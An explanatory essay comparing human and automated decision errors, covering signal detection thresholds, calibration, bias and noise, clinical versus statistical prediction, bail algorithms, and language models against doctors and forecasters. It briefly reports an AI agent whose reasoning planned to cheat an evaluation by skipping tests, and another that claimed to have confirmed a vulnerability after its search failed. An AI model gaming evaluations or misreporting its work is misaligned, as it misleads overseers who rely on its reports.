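# How people and automated systems err when they decide under uncertainty

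## How can human and machine errors be compared?

A decision under uncertainty is a choice that must be made before the relevant facts are known. A doctor starts treatment without being sure of the diagnosis, or a bank lends without knowing whether the borrower will repay. Automated systems now make many such choices. They include simple formulas that turn a few facts about a case into a score, the software that steers driverless cars, and, most recently, AI agents. These agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. All of these systems make errors, as do the people they replace or assist.

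Human and machine errors can be compared by their *error profiles*: how often each decision-maker errs, in which direction, on which cases, with how much harm, and how visibly. A count of wrong decisions per thousand measures only the first of these. Two decision-makers with the same error rate can fail on different cases, in opposite directions, and with very different amounts of harm, and one's errors may be obvious while the other's go unnoticed.

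### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe a commuter who chooses each day between a bicycle and a car. It rains on half of all days, and half of the wet days bring heavy rain. Cycling is worth 100 points on a dry day, −10 in light rain and −90 in heavy rain. Driving is worth 100 points on a wet day and −50 on a dry one. Both choices have an expected value of 25 points, so a commuter who cycles and gets soaked has not made an error.

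Even when there was an error, the damage is a poor measure of it. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, complains that managers, journalists and lawyers presume a huge blunder behind every death, when the cause was often a common slip. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but the same kind of slip at the controls of a nuclear plant can help to destroy it. In *Human error* (2000), Reason attributes the difference to the defences around the person. Hazardous systems have many protective layers, each with holes, and harm normally follows only when the holes line up. An accident count therefore measures the decision-maker and the defences together. A machine with a human safety driver, for example, will have a better record than its decisions alone would produce.

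### False alarms, misses and the threshold for acting

An airport screener, for example, must decide whether to open a bag. Opening a bag that holds a prohibited item is a hit, and waving a harmless one through is a correct rejection. The two possible errors are a *false alarm*, which is acting when one should not have (opening a harmless bag), and a *miss*, which is failing to act when one should have (letting a prohibited item through).

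Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why these errors trade off. Each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence, say how suspicious the shapes on the X-ray look. Bags with prohibited items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off sorts them perfectly. Raise the cut-off and false alarms fall while misses rise; lower it and the reverse happens. Only better evidence, or better use of it, can reduce both at once. The usual measure of the ability to tell the groups apart is sensitivity, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives as

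$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of real targets that the screener catches, $F$ is the share of harmless cases that set off a false alarm, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The formula assumes that the evidence for both groups follows bell curves of equal spread.

The best place for the cut-off depends on what the errors cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a bag holds a prohibited item, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss. Opening the bag has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. Leaving it shut has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Opening is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_{miss}$, which rearranges to

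$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

This is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which a decision-maker should act. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's medical version, in which the doctor compares the expected values of treating and not treating. In this version, $C_{FA}$ is what a healthy patient loses through needless treatment, and $C_{miss}$ is what a sick patient loses by going without treatment. Each loss is measured relative to the right action in the same situation. If a treatment does nothing for a disease, $C_{miss}$ is zero however severe the disease, and the threshold rises to 100%.

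Thresholds therefore vary widely among sensible people. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near-certainty before they start chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out.

Suppose two screeners each make 50 errors in 1,000 bags. Screener A has 20 misses and 30 false alarms, and Screener B has 5 misses and 45 false alarms. If a miss does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, A's errors do 20 × 20 + 30 = 430 units of harm and B's do 5 × 20 + 45 = 145. The screeners would tie if both kinds of error were equally harmful, and A would do better if false alarms were worse than misses.

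Whether Screener B reads X-rays better or is just more willing to open bags depends on how many bags held something. If 100 did, A caught 80% of them and B caught 95%, and the formula gives a sensitivity of about 2.7 for A and 3.3 for B, so B reads the images better. But A's threshold is also badly placed. With a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to open any bag whose probability of holding something exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The third row of the table shows what A would achieve by following this rule with the same sensitivity.

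| | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 430 |
| Screener B | 5 | 45 | 50 | 145 |
| Screener A at the 4.8% threshold | about 5 | about 134 | about 139 | about 236 |

Screener A would make nearly three times as many errors, but at little more than half the cost. Changing the threshold could not close the remaining gap with Screener B.

### Stated confidence

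The threshold rule depends on a probability, which can be wrong. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so calibrated claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Overconfidence* is confidence higher than accuracy justifies. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A person or system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

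The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose a program reports a 10% chance of a prohibited item for each of the 1,000 bags. Since 100 of them hold one, the program is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, but it is useless because it cannot tell the bags apart. A second program reports 60% for each of the 100 bags with a prohibited item and 40% for each of the 900 harmless ones. It discriminates perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated and has a worse Brier score, 0.16. At a threshold of 4.8%, a screener who trusted either program would open every bag. Reading the second program's 60% as 100% and its 40%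 as 0% would eliminate its errors, but no such adjustment could make the first program useful, because it reports the same number for every bag.

### Bias and noise

Many decisions rest on an estimate of a quantity, such as a price or a dose, and there the useful split is between *bias*, error that leans consistently one way, and *noise*, unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case. Write each error as the average error plus a deviation from that average. When one squares and averages, the cross terms cancel, because the deviations sum to zero, and what remains is

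$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}$$

with noise measured as the variance of the judgments.

Say five insurance adjusters estimate a loss that turns out to be 100, and their figures are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. Their average is 10 too high, so bias squared is 100. The variance is 200, and the mean squared error is 300. A program that returns 117 every time is more biased than the adjusters as a group, but with no noise its squared error is 289, slightly better than theirs. The comparison turns around if the insurer averages the five human figures, because the average of 110 has a squared error of only 100. Averaging five copies of the program still gives 117. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several decision-makers, or many copies of one system, make on the same case. (Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they have noise too.)

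### Classes of human error, and their machine counterparts

So far the measures apply to anything that decides. Reason's classification was made for people, and it starts from intention. If the plan was sound but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned and the plan was inadequate, it is a mistake. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* has medical examples:

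- **Slip:** a physician writes 5 milligrams for 0.5.
- **Lapse:** a nurse delivers a dose late.
- **Rule-based mistake:** a physician adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble, but uses the wrong formula.
- **Knowledge-based mistake:** a junior doctor does not know that the dose needs adjusting.

Unlike slips, lapses and mistakes, *violations* are deliberate departures from a rule. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the HSE, says they are rarely malicious and are usually well-meant attempts to get the job done. The classes matter because their remedies differ. Training helps against mistakes, but the HSE warns that it cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which skilled people make when their attention is elsewhere. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died.

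AI agents make errors that look like slips. *Taxi* (2026) counted small errors by four language models working as agents on software-security tasks. Wrong tool arguments, such as a path to a file that does not exist, occurred 7 to 19 times per 1,000 steps. Another model scored the errors, so the rates are rough. It is also hard to tell whether these are slips in Reason's sense, because a wrong path may come from carrying out a good plan badly or from a false assumption about where the file is, which would make it a mistake.

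Human lapses also have machine counterparts. The failure modes in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) include missing something already in the context, stopping too early, and repeating the same step, much as a person loses their place after an interruption. The causes differ, however, because programs do not suffer from fatigue or worry. Their performance does decline over long tasks, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which sorted more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, treats the build-up of context as a separate bottleneck.

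Human and machine reasoning resemble each other most closely in their mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly. This method reproduced about half of the human errors and slightly more than half of the machine errors. The most common fault in both groups was tying the rule to the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the odd shape out, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, which fitted the first two examples but not the third.

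Whether machines commit violations is contested, because a violation requires knowingly departing from a rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction, counting a harmful output as a mistake only if the system did not know that it would lead to harm its developer did not intend. It is difficult to establish what a system knew. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort agent errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision and execution, which they treat as descriptions of behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. They cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. This is about the closest example of a violation in the evidence, but they caution that such reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action.

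People and models can make similar types of errors but fail on different cases. LeGris and colleagues compared success rates on each puzzle and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. The second range probably overstates how alike different models are, because three of the four configurations were one model at different effort settings. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also reports a lower correlation between human and model errors (0.41) than between the errors of two separate models (0.60). In that study, human committees scored 62.5% and the AI scored 65.3%.

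Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. *AI Mismatches* (2025) gives the example of a spelling mistake in a word processor, which anyone can spot. In one case from *Taxi*, an agent's search failed, but the failure was much harder to notice because the agent's next line was "I have completed the analysis and confirmed the vulnerability".

### Three kinds of hesitation

Hesitation here means any delay, refusal or request for confirmation before acting. It comes in three forms, with different effects on errors.

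A decision-maker may have a higher threshold for acting, like a doctor who wants near-certainty before starting chemotherapy. With the same evidence, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Whether it counts as caution depends on which act is being considered. A driver who hesitates to overtake has a high threshold for overtaking, and so a low threshold for staying behind. Screener B opens more bags than Screener A, and most passengers would call B more careful, even though B has the lower threshold for opening a bag.

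Another form is delaying a decision to gather more evidence. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor drops the diagnosis; above the upper one, the doctor treats; and between them, the doctor investigates further. A good test makes it easier to distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't, so delay can reduce both false alarms and misses, though it takes time and the test may do harm. Deciding when to stop gathering evidence requires its own calculation. Waiting without gathering new evidence takes time but doesn't reduce either kind of error.

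A decision maker can also hand over the case. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper on rural clinics in Burkina Faso, widens the decision threshold to include referral to a higher level of care. The result of a handover depends on who receives the case. A second copy of the same program tends to repeat the error, and a person may simply follow the program's suggestion, a tendency known as automation bias.

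## Who makes fewer errors on average, experts or algorithms?

Researchers have compared experts with algorithms for almost a century, mostly using algorithms simple enough to work out on paper. In a typical study, an expert and a formula predict the same thing about the same people, such as which prisoners will break parole or which students will earn good grades, and researchers count how often each is right. The formula is usually at least as accurate as the expert. Few results in social science have held up so consistently, but the studies cover a particular kind of question, and people still disagree about how far the result applies to other kinds.

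### The clinical-statistical debate

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. It is the earliest comparison of experts and algorithms known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

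Prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions did about as well as Burgess's count at identifying men who would succeed on parole, but worse overall at identifying men who would fail. By Recht's figures, 51% of the men the count marked as likely violators did violate parole. One psychiatrist matched that rate, and another reached 30%. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man. Skipping hard cases should improve accuracy on the rest, so the comparison gave the psychiatrists an advantage.

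The psychologist Paul Meehl drew a general question from such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In a clinical prediction, a person combines the facts in their head, while in a statistical prediction, also called actuarial or mechanical, a fixed procedure combines them. The facts can be of any kind, so a formula can use a psychiatrist's impression of a patient if someone records it as a score.

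For a 1941 study, Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were subjective psychiatric judgements, and the weights came from earlier research and Wittman's own judgement. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results for 343 patients, sorted by outcome into five groups. Across all five groups, weighted by size, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The staff probably had an advantage, because a staff meeting also rated how well the treatment had worked. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful, but simple addition combined them much more accurately than the psychiatrists did.

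Experts can fail to beat a formula even when they have more information. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and school results. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades as accurately as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

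Meehl found about 20 such studies, and Grove and Meehl say that none, properly scored, favoured the clinicians. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in *Science* (*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*), there were nearly a hundred studies with much the same result. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's work on a personality test that psychologists used to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Goldberg's rule added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others. It was right 70% of the time, while 29 judges averaged 62% and the best reached 67%.

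### How large is the advantage?

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, on topics from medical diagnosis to parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. According to Grove and Meehl, experts and formulas had to make predictions about the same individuals, and no formula had information that the expert lacked. In most studies, the expert had more information. The researchers took the median difference between expert and formula within each study and counted it as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

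By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the expert. Across different versions of the analysis, Grove and colleagues found that formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The researchers had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favoured experts had no obvious feature in common. Experience and training made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview.

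Because experts and formulas often tied, a defender of experts can say that trusting them sacrificed no accuracy in about half of the studies. Grove and Meehl reply that an equally accurate formula is still preferable because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

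Two later reviews looked at narrower fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. Recht reports that the formula did better in 52% of the 48 comparisons in that sample, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) used 25 samples of job applicants and students. It measured how strongly the experts' and the formulas' predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect prediction.

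| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues calculate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if it combines the information by judgement rather than by formula. The formula's advantage is less certain in some rows than in others. It disappeared for two of the outcomes under the strictest statistical correction, and the expert figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. In one study in that row, with 38 students, faculty ratings clearly beat the formula.

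All these figures are averages over false alarms and misses, and experts and algorithms may balance those errors differently. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that doctors and rules probably differ because they use different thresholds for calling a patient positive. If so, which method is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does for a given condition, and adjusting the rule's threshold might remove the difference.

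### Consistency and noise

Why would a crude sum beat a trained professional who has the same facts? Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Suppose a manager rates job applicants on the basis of several cues, such as test scores and work history. Statisticians can fit one formula that predicts later performance from the cues, and another that predicts the manager's ratings from the same cues. The second formula is a model of the manager. The correlation $r_a$ between the manager's ratings and actual performance then breaks down as

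$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best formula predicts performance, $R_s$ is how closely the manager sticks to their own usual weighting, and $G$ is how closely that weighting agrees with the best one. $C$ measures insight that neither formula captures. If the manager departs from their usual weighting for good reasons, $C$ is positive and the second term adds to their accuracy.

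Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that $C$ is usually zero or very small. If it is zero, the manager's accuracy is $G R_e R_s$, while the accuracy of the model of the manager is $G R_e$, which is higher whenever the manager is at all inconsistent. With $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.6$ and $R_s = 0.8$, the manager scores 0.43, the model of the manager scores 0.54, and the best formula scores 0.60. A manager who decides that work history matters more for one particular applicant therefore makes predictions less accurate on average. Goldberg found this effect with real judges in 1970, when formulas that imitated experts made better predictions than the experts did.

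In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that giving every cue the same weight often beats expert judgement, and that even random weights can do so if each has the right sign. Such models are "improper" because their weights are not optimised. They work because cues such as school grades and test scores tend to rise and fall together, so different positive weightings rank people in nearly the same order. Most of the skill lies in choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Optimised weights still help a little, and Grove and Meehl report that they gave the best results in the 136 studies.

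Experts disagree with each other as well as with their own earlier judgments. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend measuring disagreement between experts with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. In an older study described in the book, 208 American federal judges set sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by about 3.5 years on average.

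A noise audit can be done without knowing the right answer, which makes it useful for matters such as sentencing. For the same reason, it cannot detect bias. A fixed formula has no noise, but if it is biased, everyone who uses it makes the same error.

### Do the terms of the contest favour the formula?

Recht accepts all this evidence but argues that statistical rules win almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. In that contest, the question must have a small set of possible answers, the facts must be available as machine-readable data, and only average performance counts.

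The argument goes as follows. Put all cases with identical data into one group, and let $q$ be the share of them in which the event happens. If a forecaster gives every case in the group the probability $p$, their average Brier score (the squared-error measure, where lower is better) is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

No choice of $p$ affects the last term. The first is smallest when $p = q$, so the best prediction is the group's rate. A table of past cases will estimate that rate well if the future resembles the past. If 70% of a group of borrowers repay, predicting 70% for each of them scores 0.21. An expert who predicts 50% for some and 90% for others, with no information to tell them apart, scores 0.25. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of scoring method already determines the best procedure.

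The algebra is correct, but "almost by definition" overstates what it explains. It concerns the best possible rule, and many of the rules that beat experts were not optimal. Burgess only counted factors, and Wittman did not fit weights to data. An experienced psychiatrist could estimate $q$ better than a crude count does without contradicting the algebra. Psychiatrists seldom do, but that is an empirical finding about people. The experts in most studies also had more information than the formula, which gave them an advantage.

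Recht's conditions are more useful as limits on where the result applies. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and someone still has to notice that a patient is withdrawn before a formula can use that fact. The assumption that the future resembles the past can also fail. Recht points out that medical risk scores become ineffective within years but may stay unchanged for decades. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried, arguing that what makes a good manager has changed little over time and that a weighted sum still works when the ideal weights shift, unless a cue starts to predict the opposite outcome. Both may be right about their own fields, since a disease or its treatment can change faster than the qualities employers look for. A medical formula therefore probably needs to be checked more often than a hiring formula.

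People have objected to scoring by averages since the 1940s, when the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a group's 80% rate of reoffending does not give any one member an 80% chance of reoffending. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers. One revolver holds one live round and the other holds five. The player will pull the trigger only once, but nobody would call the odds irrelevant. This seems to refute the claim that averages have no bearing on individuals. It does not address Recht's other complaint, that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

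### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays at home, and the table's prediction will be wrong because it doesn't account for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people can spot such facts, but asked how often they are right when they think they have found one. A forecaster who predicts "cinema" every week is wrong on 10% of Fridays. Changing the prediction to "home" reduces errors only if Glotz stays at home on more than half of the Fridays when the forecaster makes the change. The ordinary odds of his staying at home are 1 to 9, so the new fact must be more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose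 Glotz looks tired, and this is twice as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. The odds of his staying at home rise only to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, so a forecaster who changes the prediction will be wrong on about 82% of those Fridays.

The large reviews offer a rough test of how people use this freedom. In most of Grove's studies, experts had information that the formula lacked, so they could have spotted decisive facts such as a broken leg, yet they rarely predicted better than the formula. Many of them presumably treated minor facts as decisive. The reviews cannot show that decisive facts are unimportant, however. If such a fact turns up in one case in a hundred, a person who catches every one gains at most one percentage point of accuracy over the formula. Grove's threshold for a clear difference was about ten points, so that gain would hardly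 affect the results.

A one-point difference in accuracy can still matter a great deal if the errors are severe. For example, a formula might recommend penicillin for a patient whose allergy appears only on a bracelet. Overruling the formula for that patient could be worth more than many small improvements elsewhere. So it makes sense to let people overrule a formula because of specific, checkable facts, and to record how those cases turn out. Meehl wanted such records too, and wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word."

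### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Comparing a formula with a person is harder when the person's decision determines which outcomes become known. An American judge who sets bail must predict whether a defendant will return to court if released, but the answer becomes known only if the judge releases the defendant. This *selective labels* problem also affects banks, which never learn whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

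An algorithm can look better than it is when its data cover only the defendants whom judges released. Suppose judges release some young men with long records because their families have come to court to support them, and most of those men return for trial. If the data do not record whether a family came, an algorithm trained on these cases would rate young men with long records as fairly safe. It would then recommend releasing other young men with long records, including those whom judges had jailed because no family came.

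Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using several hundred thousand arrests in New York City. They trained the algorithm on the criminal record, current charge and age of released defendants. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges had similar cases. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those cases were known. The algorithm then selected the riskiest of these defendants for jail until the total jailed matched the rate of a stricter judge. The researchers could then compare how well the algorithm and the stricter judges chose the additional people to jail.

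The algorithm chose better than the judges. In the researchers' simulation of a full policy, it could reduce crime (chiefly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without raising crime. Judges made some of their worst errors with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of those the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then failed to appear. A model of the judges' own decisions also outperformed the judges, as Goldberg's work would suggest.

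The headline percentages are less certain than the basic finding. The comparison between lenient and strict judges uses actual outcomes, but the full simulation also relies on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The gains are also upper limits, because they assume that judges would follow the algorithm. A judge may also reasonably care about something other than the predicted outcome, such as whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed.

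### Language models against doctors and forecasters

Language models relax two of Recht's conditions, because they can read ordinary medical notes and answer open-ended questions such as "what is wrong with this patient?" Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested these abilities in a study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. They used a preview version of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, so newer models may do better.

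The most realistic part of the study used 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study* reports that the researchers gave the model and two doctors the patients' written records at three stages of care, beginning with the first assessment on arrival. Other doctors then rated the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model did at least as well as the doctors at every stage. Its lead was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. At that stage, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors.

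The model missed about a third of the diagnoses, and the doctors missed nearly half. The sample was small, with 76 patients and two doctors, and the model correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor. The model also did better in other parts of the study, which used published case reports and invented cases and compared it with a much larger group of physicians.

The design also removed some of the doctors' usual advantages, because they worked from records and never met the patients. They could not notice a broken leg that nobody had written down. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might get the diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. A score for correct diagnoses does not include these false alarms. The researchers call for prospective trials, which would follow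 what happens to patients when their doctors can use such a system.

Machines have had more trouble forecasting world events, even though the questions usually have yes-or-no answers and researchers score the forecasts by averages, which suits Recht's conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In results from October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Leading models had already overtaken the general public.

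That gap may have closed since, because the institute projected parity around November 2026, with a wide margin either way. The comparison is also uncertain because the superforecasters and the newer models mostly answered different questions, so it depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In some versions of the test, models also see the current price on a prediction market, which already reflects human traders' judgement. A model that does well by staying close to that price is using a good human forecast, which is easier than producing one.

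## How do overconfidence and self-doubt affect human decisions?

People who decide under uncertainty also have to judge how likely they are to be right. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis starts treatment, while a doctor with doubts orders another test or asks a colleague. Overconfidence leads people to act on wrong answers and ignore good advice, and excessive self-doubt leads them to keep collecting evidence that will not improve the decision, or to do nothing when they should act. Psychologists have studied overconfidence far more than self-doubt, and they have argued for decades about how much of the overconfidence is real.

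### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers use "overconfidence" for three different errors. *Overestimation* is rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student with three correct answers believes she has five. *Overplacement* is rating oneself too highly compared with other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. To test for overprecision, researchers usually ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. In earlier studies, people's ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

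Many researchers had assumed that these errors have the same cause. Moore and Healy tested this with 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as science, films and sport. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money if their estimates were accurate.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
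|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column is the lead students thought they had over the other participant, minus their real lead. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but underrated themselves compared with others. On easy quizzes, they did the reverse. The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Experienced drivers tend to think they are better than average, while beginners tend to think they are worse. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet they believe other smokers are at greater risk.

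Moore and Healy explain the pattern as reasonable guessing from poor information. A student expects a score of $m$ before the quiz, say 5 out of 10, and finishes with a rough feeling, $y$, about how it went. Since the feeling may be wrong, her best estimate lies between the two:

$$\text{estimated score} = w\,m + (1-w)\,y$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when her information is worse. She knows less about other people's scores than about her own, so $w$ is larger when she estimates theirs. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 for her own score and 0.6 for another student's. After an easy quiz that feels like a 9, she estimates 8.2 for herself and 6.6 for the other student. If both scored 9, she has underestimated herself but still wrongly believes she is ahead. After a hard quiz that feels like a 1, she estimates 1.8 for herself and 3.4 for the other student. If both scored 1, she has overestimated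 herself but wrongly believes she is behind.

Because these errors can come from sensible reasoning, Moore and Healy doubt that experience will correct them. Their students' estimates did not improve over the 18 quizzes.

Overprecision was more consistent, appearing on easy and hard quizzes and in estimates of both the students' own scores and other people's. The students' 90% ranges contained the true score 73% of the time. This figure rose from 55% before a quiz, when they knew little about it, to about 85% afterwards. Better information therefore reduced overprecision but did not eliminate it. Moore and Healy's theory does not explain why overprecision occurs.

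### The hard-easy effect and its critics

Most research on overestimation uses questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People choose an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. When they say they are 90% confident, they are typically right 70% to 80% of the time. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. This pattern is called the *hard-easy effect*, and Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips described it in more detail in a 1982 review.

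Psychologists proposed several flaws in human thinking to explain overconfidence, such as a tendency to recall only the evidence that supports one's answer. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) offered another explanation, random error. Suppose that someone is right 75% of the time and knows it, but reports this confidence erratically, sometimes as 60% and sometimes as 90%. They will be right 75% of the time in both cases, so they will look overconfident when they say 90% and underconfident when they say 60%, even though their underlying belief is correct.

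Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added two problems. The confidence scale has ends, so a person who is certain can only err by reporting too little confidence, and a person who is guessing can only err by reporting too much. Luck also affects how hard a test appears to be. For example, a perfectly calibrated person might take several 20-question tests, with a 75% chance of getting each question right. If she is unlucky and gets 13 right (65%), the test looks hard and she appears overconfident by 10 percentage points. If she is lucky and gets 17 right (85%), the test looks easy and she appears underconfident by 10.

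Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how general this problem is. Let $d$ be the share of correct answers on a test and $f$ the person's average confidence, so that overconfidence is $f-d$. The hard-easy effect means that overconfidence falls as $d$ rises, or in other words that the two have a negative covariance:

$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d) < 0$$

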